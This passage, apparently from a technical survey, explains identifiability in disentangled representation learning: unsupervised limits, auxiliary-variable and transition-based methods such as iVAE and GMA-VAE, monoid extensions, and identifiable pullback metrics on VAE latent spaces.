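Someone with only observations can't use the scores to identify the good runs, because computing them requires the true factors. Locatello and colleagues looked for substitutes that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, and found none that reliably predicted the scores. They also tried choosing the settings on one dataset and using them on another. When only the random seed changed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset with the same score, and to 54.9%, barely above chance, when the score changed too.

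The penalties didn't reliably produce independent coordinates either. A VAE encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate and draws the code at random from the resulting Gaussian. Stronger penalties generally made the coordinates of the random codes less correlated. But people normally use the means as the representation, and the means became more correlated for all but one of the methods examined.

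The results could vary between seeds because the data leaves the choice of factors open, or because training gets stuck in poor solutions. The experiment also used one architecture, mostly synthetic images and a fixed range of penalties. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, reached the same main conclusions with over 14,000 models, eight datasets and seven scores.

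Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to train disentangled models on seven datasets and to identify which models were disentangled. The labels could be imprecise.

### Why the group definition is not an escape

The mixed factors z′ pass the statistical test of disentanglement just as position and hue do. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt that searching for independent coordinates will find the true factors.

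The symmetry-based definition determines which of the two is correct, because moving the object changes both coordinates of z′. Although the definition doesn't involve probabilities, it doesn't avoid the problem. To apply it, we need to know how the group acts on the images, and a collection of separate images doesn't contain that information.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the group consists of pairs of real numbers (s, t), where s is added to a₁ and t to a₂. Then s changes only the position and t only the hue. The same group can also act by adding s to a′₁ and t to a′₂. Both actions contain the same moves but split them into two subgroups differently, as with the diagonal moves on the grid. Position and hue are disentangled under the first action, and the mixed factors are disentangled under the second. The images are the same in both cases, so knowing that the group is a product of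 two copies of the real numbers doesn't help choose between the two pairs of factors.

In the grid world, the frequencies of the images carry no information about the factors. If all N³ states are equally common, we can reassign the images to the states in any way without changing how often each image appears. Images of neighbouring states may look alike, and a method could use this, but it would then be relying on a measure of similarity between images, which is an extra assumption about their geometry.

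Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that symmetry-based learning needs transitions rather than separate observations.

### Using time or class as an auxiliary variable

Independence is much more informative if each observation comes with an auxiliary variable u, such as its recording time or a class label. The factors must be independent among observations with the same u, and their distributions must change with u.

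Khemakhem and colleagues give an example with two independent Gaussian factors of mean zero, whose variances are u and u². At u = 1, both variances are 1, so rotating the factors doesn't change their distribution. At u = 2, the variances are 2 and 4. After a 45° rotation, the coordinates (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2 each have variance 3, and their covariance is (2 − 4)/2 = −1. Their correlation is −1/3, so they aren't independent, and we can rule out the rotation.

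Ruling out all nonlinear alternatives takes stronger conditions. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that the n factors have the density

p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u))

Each factor has k functions Tᵢⱼ, whose coefficients λᵢⱼ change with u. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, k = 2 and the functions are z and z². Qᵢ doesn't depend on u, and Zᵢ(u) makes the density integrate to one. The main conditions of their first theorem are:

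- The map b from factors to observations is injective. The observations may also contain independent noise, as long as it meets a mild condition that Gaussian noise satisfies.
- The functions Tᵢⱼ are differentiable almost everywhere, and none of the k functions for a factor is redundant.
- There are nk + 1 values of u for which the coefficients differ enough. If λ(u) is the list of all nk coefficients, the differences λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀) must form an invertible matrix.

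The two-factor example needs three values of u. Ten Gaussian factors with changing means and variances would need at least 21.

The proof compares two models that fit the same data for every u. Without noise, the log-density of an observation x is a sum of terms that depend only on x, terms that depend only on u, and the product T(z)·λ(u), where z = b⁻¹(x). The terms in x alone include the effect of b on volumes, which is the hard part of a nonlinear problem. But this effect is the same for every u. Subtracting the equation for u₀ from the equations for the other values therefore removes it and leaves nk linear equations. Solving them gives

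T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c

where z̃ and T̃ belong to the second model, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. The unknown nonlinear mixing has become a linear one.

A can still mix the factors, so this isn't yet disentanglement. Two further theorems rule out the mixing under mild smoothness conditions, one for k ≥ 2 and the other for k = 1 when the Tᵢ are non-monotonic functions, such as z². Each learned coordinate is then an invertible function of a single true factor, though the order of the factors remains unknown.

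The theorems don't cover Gaussian factors for which u changes only the mean. Suppose the label "morning" or "evening" shifts the average position and hue but leaves both variances at 1. The distribution for each label is still round, so rotating the factors and their means together leaves the data unchanged, no matter how many labels of this kind are collected.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the approach with iVAE, a VAE that receives u. They simulated five factors whose distributions changed between 40 time segments, and mixed them with a neural network. The average correlation between the true factors and the matching learned coordinates was above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a third variant failed to recover the factors. The simulated data satisfied the assumptions by design, so the test shows that training can find the factors when the theory applies, but not whether real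 factors are independent given a time or a class. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew a claim that the theorem covers discrete observations, after finding an error in the proof.

The theorem also fits some symmetry-based factors poorly. It treats each factor as a single number, whereas a rabbit's pose takes three. Even if one could describe pose by three numbers that are independent given u, the theorem wouldn't show that they form a single factor. Three numbers also can't describe all orientations continuously and without repetition, so one would have to leave some orientations out.

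### Choosing what to add

Someone who has only observations needs at least one further source of information. The main options require different checks:

| Added information | What to check | What it can determine | What may remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | The records show which transformation was applied, and the transformations cover every factor | The parts that respond to each group of transformations | The coordinates inside each part |
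| A metric | The factors are orthogonal, and lengths within one factor don't depend on the others | The split into curved factors | The split among flat factors, including all one-dimensional ones |
| A restricted map with independent factors | The map really belongs to the restricted class; if it is linear, at most one factor is Gaussian | In the linear case, each factor up to order and scale | For nonlinear maps, it depends on the restriction |
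| An auxiliary variable, such as time or class | The factors are independent given the variable, and it changes more than the means of Gaussian factors | Each one-dimensional factor, up to order and an invertible remapping | Which coordinates together form a larger factor, such as pose |

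## Learning the factors from observed transformations

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that symmetry-based disentanglement requires transitions. In their example, a disc is red, green or blue, and repeated hue shifts take it either from red to green to blue and back to red, or from red to blue to green and back to red. These two worlds have the same states, group of hue shifts and images, and differ only in how the group acts, so the images alone don't show which colour comes next.

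Suppose that an encoder f is equivariant in one of these worlds under a chosen action on its vectors. In the other world, some transformation g takes some state w to a different state than it does in the first, and this state has a different vector because f is injective. But g·f(w) is the same in both worlds, so it no longer matches, and equivariance fails. Since either world could have produced the images, no method can choose the right action from images alone. A single observed transition in which a step takes red to green is enough to tell the two worlds apart.

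The theorem also gives a minimum number of alternative worlds, but that number is too high. For one factor with three hues, the formula gives five alternatives, but three hues have only two cyclic orders, so there is only one alternative, which is enough for the argument.

With three hues, the two orders are the reverse of each other, so the same encoder works in both worlds if we reverse the rotation of its vectors. With four hues, the encoder itself can be wrong. Suppose it places red, yellow, green and blue at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so that a step in this order is a quarter turn. If the true order is red, green, yellow, blue, a step has to take red at (1, 0) to green at (−1, 0), and green to yellow at (0, 1). No linear map does both, because a linear map that takes (1, 0) to (−1, 0) also takes (−1, 0) back to (1, 0).

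### What earlier methods need in advance

The four methods described here train an encoder and a decoder with matrices that should predict the effect of each action. Transitions show what each action does, but not which actions belong to the same factor. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues built this grouping into their method, Forward-VAE. Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020) instead used rotation matrices and a penalty in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*. Tonnaer and colleagues proposed LSBD-VAE, which needs the most prior knowledge of the four. Keurti, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried to do without most of that knowledge in *Homomorphism Autoencoder*.

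| Method | What the user supplies | What training has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-VAE | The factor that each action changes, and the number of dimensions for each factor | The encoder and the matrix entries inside each block |
| Rotation matrices (Quessard and colleagues) | The size of the vector, and the assumption that actions are rotations | The encoder, the angles and the split |
| LSBD-VAE | The group, its split and the matrix for every transformation, with transformation labels for some of the data | The encoder |
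| Homomorphism Autoencoder | The number and sizes of the blocks, or a penalty that favours blocks | The encoder, the matrices and the assignment of factors to blocks |

For a grid without colour, Forward-VAE represents each of the four moves with a 4×4 matrix. The matrices for left and right have one trainable 2×2 block, and those for up and down have theirs in the other two coordinates. All other entries are fixed to those of the identity matrix. After training on 15,000 transitions, the mean squared difference from the ideal rotation matrices was of the order of 10⁻⁴. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues made all 16 entries of each matrix trainable, the action was still linear, but the representation no longer separated horizontal from vertical position. The model had therefore learned the action from the transitions, but the separation depended on the block structure imposed on the matrices.

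Quessard and colleagues write each action's matrix as a product of rotations, one for every pair of coordinates. In four dimensions, this gives six angles per action. The penalty adds up the squares of all the angles except the largest, which encourages each action to rotate a single plane. On a 10×10 grid that wraps around at the edges, moving up or down became a 36° rotation in one plane, and moving left or right became a 36° rotation in another. The method also found the structure of a grid in which each position was a list of zeros with a single 1. All positions are equally dissimilar in this format, and two VAEs trained on separate observations found no structure.

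In a harder test, Quessard and colleagues rotated a teapot about three axes and changed the background colour. The method used three coordinates for the rotations and two for the colour, without labels for which actions belonged together.

The Homomorphism Autoencoder can learn from actions that change several factors at once. In experiments by Keurti and colleagues, the model received each action only after a fixed random network had scrambled it into a list of numbers, and a second network had to turn that list into a matrix. The model predicts two steps ahead, so its matrices have to give the right result when multiplied together. Keurti and colleagues prove that, under smoothness and coverage conditions, minimising the prediction and reconstruction errors produces a non-trivial linear action and an equivariant encoder, but they do not prove that the result is disentangled.

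In practice, the penalty that encourages blocks often separated the factors. In one experiment, a heart shape moved horizontally and vertically at once, and the model had eight coordinates. With the penalty, horizontal shifts rotated one pair of coordinates, vertical shifts rotated another pair, and the other four stayed fixed. But on images of a rotating bunny, the penalty produced two blocks, with three and five dimensions, although 3D rotation is a single factor. Both blocks respond to the same rotations, so counting blocks would give the wrong number of factors.

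A representation can also be entangled when its action matrices are block-diagonal. *Disentangled Representation Learning through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery* (Dang-Nhu, Annabi and Argentieri, 2026) shows this with examples from its own training runs. On a wrapped grid with two columns and three rows, where each action's matrix has two 2×2 rotation blocks, a step right could rotate the first pair of coordinates by 180° and a step up could rotate the same pair by 120°. The six positions then have six different angles. The penalty of Quessard and colleagues is zero because each action uses a single rotation, but the representation is entangled because both actions change the same two coordinates.

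### Grouping the actions before splitting the vector

Dang-Nhu and colleagues avoid this problem by working out which actions belong together before splitting the representation. Each transition in their data has a label for the action, such as "action 3", but no information about what the actions have in common.

Step 1 trains an encoder h, a decoder and an unconstrained matrix A(g) for each action g. One part of the loss is the squared distance between A(g)h(x) and h(x′), where x and x′ are the images before and after the action. The other is the error in reconstructing x′ from h(x′) plus random noise. The noise prevents the encoder from shrinking all vectors towards a point, because the decoder could then no longer distinguish them. This model, called A-VAE, learns a linear action, but the action is usually entangled, as it was for Forward-VAE without its blocks.

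Step 2 groups the actions using these matrices. It compares two actions g and g′ by asking whether g has the same effect as g′ followed by one or more repetitions of some available action u. For a given u and number of repetitions m, the discrepancy is the average over images of

‖A(g)h(x) − A(u)ᵐA(g′)h(x)‖

The pseudo-distance between g and g′ is the smallest discrepancy over all available actions u and all m up to a limit M. This minimum also includes the cases where u comes before g′ instead of after it, and where g and g′ swap roles.

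For example, a step right has the same effect as a step left followed by two steps right, so the distance between left and right is close to zero when M is at least 2. The experiments use M = 2. Turning a step up into a step right would take a diagonal move (one right and one down), so the distance between up and right stays large if no such move is available.

The algorithm begins with each action in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, measuring the distance between clusters by their two most distant members, and stops when the distance between the closest clusters exceeds a threshold.

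Step 3 trains a new model, GMA-VAE, with this grouping. Each action can now change only the coordinates in its group, and the other rows and columns of its matrix are those of the identity. Every coordinate has trainable weights, one for each group, which add up to one, so the user doesn't have to decide how many coordinates each group gets. A penalty pushes these weights towards zero or one. When Dang-Nhu and colleagues applied the penalty at full strength from the beginning, the coordinates were assigned to random groups before the rest of the model had learned much, so they increased its strength gradually.

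### When transitions determine the grouping

The method assumes that different states produce different images. Theorem 1 shows that every symmetry-based disentangled representation needs this, apart from differences between states that never affect what the agent observes. Suppose a cup hides either a red or a blue ball. The two states look the same, so the encoder gives them the same vector, and by equivariance the vectors after lifting the cup must also be the same. But the images now show different balls, so an injective encoder has to give them different vectors. If the encoder receives only the current image, the agent can't resolve such ambiguities by moving around, although Higgins and colleagues had suggested that it could.

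The method also assumes that each available action changes only one factor. If the intended factors are column and row, a move such as "one right, one up" breaks this assumption because it combines a step right and a step up, in either order. The pseudo-distance would place it close to both single steps.

Even with one factor per action, transitions may not determine the grouping. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compare a 2×3 grid that wraps around with a ring of six positions. On the grid, one action moves along the rows and the other along the columns. On the ring, one action jumps two positions and the other three.

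These worlds are equivalent. We can see this by numbering the positions on the ring from 0 to 5 and writing 0, 2, 4 in one row and 3, 5, 1 in the row below. A jump of two moves one place to the right, wrapping from 4 to 0 and from 1 to 3. A jump of three switches rows, swapping 0 with 3, 2 with 5, and 4 with 1. These are exactly the moves on the grid. If the six images are also the same in both worlds, we cannot tell from any amount of data whether the actions belong to two factors or to one.

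The method resolves the ambiguity by further assuming that if two actions belong to the same factor, one equals the other combined with at most M repetitions of an available action. Step 2 looks for this relationship. An action and its inverse, such as left and right, satisfy the assumption for M = 2. So does a set that contains every transformation of a factor. The jumps on the ring don't, because they differ by one position, while repeating a jump of two moves 2, 4 or 0 positions and repeating a jump of three moves 3 or 0. The method therefore reports two factors, as it would for the grid.

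If the actions on the ring were single steps forwards and backwards, the method would report one factor for the same ring. On a wrapped square grid with an odd number of columns, it would find diagonal factors if the agent had only the two diagonal moves and their inverses. The method is unsupervised only in how it groups the actions, and someone still chooses the decomposition by deciding which actions to provide.

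Theorem 2, on the grouping of actions, assumes that all three conditions hold, that the number of states is finite, and that the dataset contains every possible transition. If the loss in step 1 converges to its minimum, then at some point in training, two actions belong to the same factor exactly when their distance is below a threshold that can be computed from the encoder and the matrices.

The proof compares the distance for actions in the same factor with the distance for actions in different factors. Within a factor, the distance comes only from prediction errors, which shrink to zero. Across factors, the two sides of the comparison lead to different states, whose vectors move further and further apart as the reconstruction improves because the decoder has to distinguish them despite the noise. Eventually a threshold can separate the two kinds of distance, but the theorem doesn't establish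 how much training this takes. In the experiments, Dang-Nhu and colleagues used the standard deviation of the noise, 0.1, instead of the theoretical threshold because it worked better.

Theorem 3 concerns the masked model in step 3. If the grouping is correct, different states look different, each action changes one factor, the group is finite, and the data contain every transition, then any encoder that minimises the loss gives a linear disentangled representation. The condition on repeated actions is no longer necessary. The result covers only the transformations that combinations of the available actions can produce. For instance, if the only colour action shifts the hue by two steps around a ring of six, the theorem doesn't cover a shift of one step.

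Unlike the theorems about auxiliary variables, these results allow factors with several dimensions. But they require a complete record of labelled transitions, and they describe the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach.

### Experiments with discs, objects and robot arms

Dang-Nhu and colleagues first tested the grouping in four environments. Two show a disc on a 5×5 wrapped grid. In one, the colour actions cycle through red, green and blue, and in the other they apply any permutation of the image's three colour channels. The other two show two or three objects side by side, photographed from several angles. The actions rotate a single object or rearrange the objects. The permutations of three objects don't all commute, so a method that models every action as a rotation in one plane can't represent them.

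The algorithm recovered the correct grouping in every run in all four environments. The data contained every transition, and most factors had an action and its inverse, so the experiments were close to the theorem's setting.

A second test used three or four objects and less convenient actions. In one case, an object with seven orientations could turn by one or three steps, and an object with five orientations could turn by three or four. Dang-Nhu and colleagues also removed transitions by sampling only some of the actions for each state. The algorithm consistently found the correct grouping with at least two actions per state, using the same settings throughout. The random action sets still satisfied the assumptions by design, so the test shows that the method works with missing transitions, but not that it works when actions change several factors.

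Other methods also have trouble when an action changes several factors. Dang-Nhu and colleagues tested actions that changed one, two or three factors in the two-object environment. They used an independence score, which is 1 when different factors affect independent subspaces. As the number of factors per action rose from one to three, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.83 to 0.74 for the method of Quessard and colleagues, and from 0.99 to 0.84 to 0.69 for a version of LSBD-VAE that learns its matrices. Dang-Nhu and colleagues conclude that related methods implicitly assume one factor per action. But their experiment did not include the Homomorphism Autoencoder, which succeeded on the heart images with actions that changed both factors.

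When each action changed one factor, the masked model had an average independence score of at least 0.99 in all four environments, about the same as LSBD-VAE when it was given the correct matrices. Nearly all the methods scored low on some older metrics because those metrics are designed for representations with a single coordinate per factor.

Disentangling the representation helped models predict the results of long sequences of actions. In one experiment, the models received an image and a sequence of up to 10,000 actions, and had to predict the final image. The entangled models predicted well over short sequences, but their errors soon grew, and A-VAE's vectors eventually became too large for the computer to represent. Models that had learned a disentangled representation stayed accurate over much longer sequences. LSBD-VAE with the correct matrices didn't deteriorate at all, because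 multiplying exact matrices adds no error.

Keurti and colleagues had also found that the Homomorphism Autoencoder predicted 128-step sequences better than an unstructured model. But a low error at one sequence length can be misleading. In one run of the rotation method, the matrix for swapping two objects had a slightly wrong angle. Its errors accumulated to a full turn, at which point the predictions temporarily improved.

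The most informative experiment tested transitions that were missing from the training data. During training, only the right-most object ever rotated. The models then had to predict the rotation of objects in other places:

| Model | Two objects: seen | Two objects: unseen | Three objects: seen | Three objects: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled (A-VAE) | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 |
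| Disentangled (GMA-VAE) | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

With two objects, the models performed almost equally well on familiar transitions, but the entangled model's error on unseen ones was about 800 times the disentangled model's. The disentangled model's matrix for rotating an object uses only the coordinates for that object's orientation, while the entangled model's matrices can use any coordinates. An object's orientation coordinates don't change when it moves, so a rotation the disentangled model learned on the right also applies on the left.

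The two models differ in more than disentanglement. The rotation method of Quessard and colleagues allows a closer comparison, because it disentangled the two-object environment in only some runs. In those runs, the error was 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ on both seen and unseen transitions. In the entangled runs, it was 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ on seen transitions and 0.02 on unseen ones. When Dang-Nhu and colleagues instead removed half the actions at random for each state, even A-VAE predicted the missing transitions with two objects almost perfectly. Disentanglement helped most when the training data left out a whole class of combinations.

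Transitions also make it easier to choose between training runs. With separate images, Locatello and colleagues found no label-free measure that reliably identified the disentangled models. With transitions, one can compare runs by prediction error, which can be measured without knowing the factors. In the two-object environment, every masked model with a low prediction error had an independence score close to 1. The entangled models in step 1 were slightly less reliable, since a few predicted well but gave the wrong grouping. Dang-Nhu and colleagues suggest training several of these models and using the grouping that most of the best predictors agree on.

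### Continuous actions

A robot arm can turn through any angle, so it has infinitely many possible actions. Step 2 can't be applied directly, because it needs a finite list of actions to cluster, each with its own matrix, and it searches the same list for the repeated action u.

Sampling finitely many angles wouldn't fully solve the problem. A very small horizontal turn and a very small vertical turn both leave the image almost unchanged, so their matrices are close to the identity and to each other. Any fixed threshold would put small enough turns in the same group. The proof of Theorem 2 avoids this by assuming a finite number of states, which guarantees a smallest gap between the vectors of different states.

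If someone supplies the grouping, step 3 still works. A network takes the axis and the angle and produces the matrix, and Dang-Nhu and colleagues extend Theorem 3 to this case. They tested it on images of a robot arm that turned horizontally or vertically. The masked model had an average independence score of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for the rotation method and 0.71 for the Homomorphism Autoencoder. When they added random errors with a standard deviation of 24° to the angles, the scores were 0.90, 0.79 and 0.79. Each action turned the arm about only one axis, so the comparison favours methods that benefit from single-factor actions. It also doesn't test whether the method can discover the two axes.

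### Actions that cannot be undone

Dang-Nhu and colleagues don't require the inverse of each available action to be available too, so an agent may be able to step right but not left. The inverse must still exist in the group. It does on the wrapped grid, because enough steps right bring the disc back to where it started. With a wall or an edible item, some actions have no inverse.

Sometimes the group structure fails only in a few places. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues give the example of an obstacle in the grid, which disrupts only the symmetries near it. They suggest learning an approximate representation from the places where the symmetries hold.

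Dean and colleagues propose replacing the group with whatever algebra the actions form. They describe a world as a graph, with states as points and actions as labelled arrows. Two sequences of actions are equivalent if they lead to the same final state from every starting state. On a 2×2 wrapped grid, for instance, left is equivalent to right and up is equivalent to down. All sequences then reduce to four elements, which form a group: doing nothing, moving horizontally, moving vertically and doing both.

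A corridor of two cells with walls at the ends gives a different result. Stepping right always leads to the right-hand cell, even if the agent is already there, so stepping left and then right has the same effect as stepping right. Composing any two of the elements "do nothing", "left" and "right" gives one of the three. But nothing undoes "left" or "right", so the structure is only a monoid, which has composition and an identity but not necessarily inverses.

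Matrices can still describe this corridor. If the cells have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), "right" is the matrix that sends both to (0, 1). This matrix has no inverse, so it falls outside the linear definition of disentanglement. Training the free matrices in step 1 could in principle produce it, but Theorems 2 and 3 no longer apply because they assume a group.

Dean and colleagues generalise equivariance and disentanglement so that each part of the algebra can have its own equivariance condition. The hue of a disc in the corridor could then vary around a circle, with the usual group structure, while its position follows the corridor's rules.

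Eating an item is harder to separate, even if actions don't need inverses. Suppose "eat" removes the item if the agent is next to it and otherwise does nothing. How "eat" changes the item's part of the vector then depends on the part for the agent's position. Dean and colleagues also let an action be undefined in some states, but whether "eat" is available would still depend on the agent's position.

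Their algorithm computes the table of compositions for a world with finitely many states and actions, provided only the agent changes it. It starts from known states and transitions rather than images, so it doesn't replace the encoders above. It could help someone check a simulated environment before training, since the table shows whether every action has an inverse and which actions commute.

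## Choosing a metric for the representation

When the data contain only separate observations and no transitions, a well-chosen metric can supply some of the missing information. The straight-line distance between representation vectors, which is the obvious choice, depends partly on accidents of training. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model from scratch more than once on gene-expression data. The clusters of cells looked similar each time, but the distances between them changed considerably.

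### Why straight-line distances are arbitrary

These models have a decoder D, which turns a latent vector z into an observation D(z). The latent vectors together form the latent space.

Suppose we divide the first coordinate of every latent vector by 3, and make the decoder multiply it by 3 first. The new model produces the same observations with the same frequencies, so we cannot use data to choose between the models. But two latent vectors that were 3 apart along the first axis are now 1 apart.

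The Gaussian assumption in a standard VAE rules out this rescaling but allows other changes that alter distances. In two dimensions, for example, rotating each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin leaves a round Gaussian unchanged. If the angle is 0° at distance 1 and 180° at distance 2, the point (1, 0) stays in place and (2, 0) moves to (−2, 0), so the distance between them grows from 1 to 3.

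### The pullback metric

All these models produce the same observations, so we can measure a latent step by how far it moves the observation. Let J be the decoder's Jacobian at z, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂Dᵢ/∂zⱼ. For a small step δ,

D(z + δ) − D(z) ≈ Jδ

and the squared length of this change is

‖Jδ‖² = (Jδ)ᵀ(Jδ) = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ

The matrix G(z) = JᵀJ therefore gives the squared length of any small step from z. It is a metric, called the pullback metric, if J has full column rank, which means that every latent direction changes the observation. If the observations have a metric M other than the Euclidean one, the formula becomes JᵀMJ.

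The decoder D(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, 0) places a latent plane in three-dimensional space without distortion. Its metric JᵀJ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian, is the identity matrix, so the latent vectors (0, 0) and (3, 0) are 3 apart. If we divide the first latent coordinate by 3, the decoder becomes D′(z₁, z₂) = (3z₁, z₂, 0), and the same two observations have the latent vectors (0, 0) and (1, 0). The new Jacobian has columns (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the new metric is diag(9, 1). Under this metric, the step (1, 0) between the vectors has squared length 9 × 1² + 1 × 0² = 9, so its length is still 3.

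The same holds for any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. If C is the Jacobian of the map from new coordinates to old ones, the decoder's Jacobian becomes JC and the metric becomes CᵀGC. This exactly offsets the change in the steps' coordinates, so their lengths stay the same.

For vectors that are far apart, we add up the lengths of many small steps along a curve between them, which gives the length of the decoded curve. The geodesic distance is the smallest such length over all curves between the two vectors. Syrota and colleagues approximate it by decoding a series of points along a flexible curve and adjusting the curve to reduce the sum of squared distances between successive decoded points. This only requires running the decoder, but it takes an optimisation for every pair of vectors.

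### The decoder approach since 2017

Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, introduced this approach for VAEs, building on work by Tosi and colleagues from 2014. A VAE's decoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel. If J_μ and J_σ are their Jacobians, the expected metric is

J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

The second term lengthens paths into regions where the decoder becomes uncertain, so geodesics tend to stay near the data. But an ordinary network learns the standard deviation only where there is data, and its output elsewhere is arbitrary. Arvanitidis and colleagues instead used a network whose predicted standard deviation grows with distance from the data.

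They then grouped handwritten digits with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. On the digits 0, 1 and 2, agreement with the true digits (F-measure) rose from 78% with straight-line distances to 94% with geodesic distances. On 5, 6 and 9, it rose from 65% to 81%.

At that time, support for the pullback metric came from results like these. Syrota and colleagues have since proved that different models yield the same metric. They also handle uncertainty differently, by training eight decoders and comparing the outputs of randomly chosen ones at successive points, so a path is longer where the decoders' outputs differ. Other researchers have replaced pixel distance with distances between learned image features.

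### When the metric is identifiable

Syrota and colleagues consider smooth decoders that meet four assumptions:

1. The latent space is compact, which for subsets of ordinary space means closed and bounded. The range of a computer's floating-point numbers is enough.
2. The decoder is injective.
3. Its Jacobian has full column rank everywhere.
4. All the decoders under consideration have the same image, so they trace out the same manifold in observation space.

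The noise must also leave the distribution of the decoded points recoverable.

Suppose two models with decoders D_a and D_b produce the same distribution of observations. We can translate from the first latent space to the second by decoding with D_a and then inverting D_b, which gives the map A = D_b⁻¹ ∘ D_a. Since D_b(A(z)) = D_a(z), a curve in the first latent space and its translation in the second decode to the same curve, so they have the same length when measured in observation space.

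A therefore preserves the pullback metric, so angles, volumes, curvature and geodesics are identifiable. A second theorem shows that the geodesic distance between the latent vectors of any two observations is also identifiable. The coordinates remain as arbitrary as before. Unlike the theorem on auxiliary variables, the result does not require labels or independent factors.

A distance can be identifiable without being useful. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 0 between identical vectors and 1 between any two different vectors. The pullback metric is more informative because it measures changes in the observations.

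Syrota and colleagues prove that if the pullback metric is a constant multiple of the Euclidean metric, which measures straight-line distances, the decoded manifold must be flat. If the two metrics are equal, the latent coordinates are determined up to translations, rotations and reflections. A sphere can't meet either condition, just as no flat map of a hemisphere preserves all the distances on it. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) describes training the model towards a flat geometry instead, which makes distances quick to compute but distorts data from a curved manifold.

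Syrota and colleagues conclude that Euclidean distances are either unidentifiable or require a flat decoder. This is too strong if something else, such as labels, determines the coordinates. If points on a sphere are labeled with latitude and longitude, straight-line distances between the labels are well defined even though the sphere is curved, but they aren't distances along the sphere.

### Testing the distances on retrained models

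Two training runs never produce exactly the same distribution, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their geodesic distances will agree. Syrota and colleagues tested whether they do by training 30 models from different random seeds and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the 30 distances by their mean.

The first test used three classes of handwritten digits, a two-dimensional latent space and an injective decoder. The second used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with 64 latent dimensions. Its decoder might not be injective, although the decoder's Jacobian passed a check for full rank. In both tests, the geodesic distances varied less on average than the straight-line ones.

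The t-statistics for the difference were −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the faces. Both p-values were 1.00, but Syrota and colleagues' null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less, so these p-values mean only that the data give no reason to reject it. The large negative t-statistics are better evidence that geodesic distances vary less, though this evidence may be weaker than it looks because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models. Using several decoders may also have made the geodesic distances less variable.

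On the faces, images along a geodesic looked much like images along a straight line, but geodesic distances behaved differently from Euclidean ones. This is possible because a straight line can be a geodesic even when its Euclidean length differs from its length under the metric. Under the constant metric diag(9, 1), for example, geodesics are straight lines, but lengths along the first axis are three times their Euclidean values. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) also found surprisingly little curvature in VAEs trained on faces and house numbers, with straight lines close to geodesics.

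### The metric of the observations

The theorem takes the metric of observation space as given. It holds for any two models that produce the same distribution, whether the metric is pixel distance or another smooth metric, but different metrics give different geometries. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units of measurement, which make the choice easier. This argument is convincing for a position in metres, but less so for pixels.

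*Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder* (2023) notes that a small shift or crop can change an image by a large pixel distance even though it looks almost the same to a viewer. The pullback metric avoids part of this problem because it only compares neighbouring images. For example, if a soft white dot moves across a black background, the straight-line pixel distance from the starting image stops growing once the dot no longer overlaps its original position, but the length along the path keeps growing.

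Brightness causes a problem that short steps don't remove. Suppose the dot has two factors, its position x and its brightness b. The image is b times the image at full brightness, so moving a dot that is twice as bright changes the pixels twice as much. The squared length of a small step is

c²b²dx² + k²db²

where c and k depend on the dot's shape. This isn't a product metric, because the length of a step in position depends on the brightness. If we instead describe each image by its full-brightness version and log b, the squared length is c²dx² + db²/b². Each term now depends on only one factor, so the same images have a product metric.

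In practice, people replace pixel distance with the distance between features that a trained network computes from each image. *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) describes doing this by multiplying the decoder's Jacobian by the feature network's. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) instead differentiates LPIPS, a learned distance that approximates human judgements of similarity.

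Metrics based on a network's features can also produce flawed paths. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, compared paths through the latent space of one image generator under four metrics. Straight lines in latent space led to warped images, and the metric pulled back from pixel space led to incoherent blends. A metric based on a standard classifier's features did better, but images still faded or changed class abruptly. The smoothest paths came from using the features of a classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes chosen to fool a network.

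The choice of metric can also change which of two images is closer to the original. Zaher and colleagues altered animal photographs until a classifier's prediction changed. Measured in pixels, the altered images were 0.73 from the originals with an older method that penalises pixel distance, and 1.14 with their own method. Measured in the features of a separate robust network, the distances were 2.70 and 0.31. Their method was designed to keep robust-feature distances small, so these results don't prove that it is better overall.

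### Four sources of a metric

| Source | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder pullback | A smooth decoder with a full-rank Jacobian, and a metric on observations | It has the faults of the observation metric and is unreliable far from the data |
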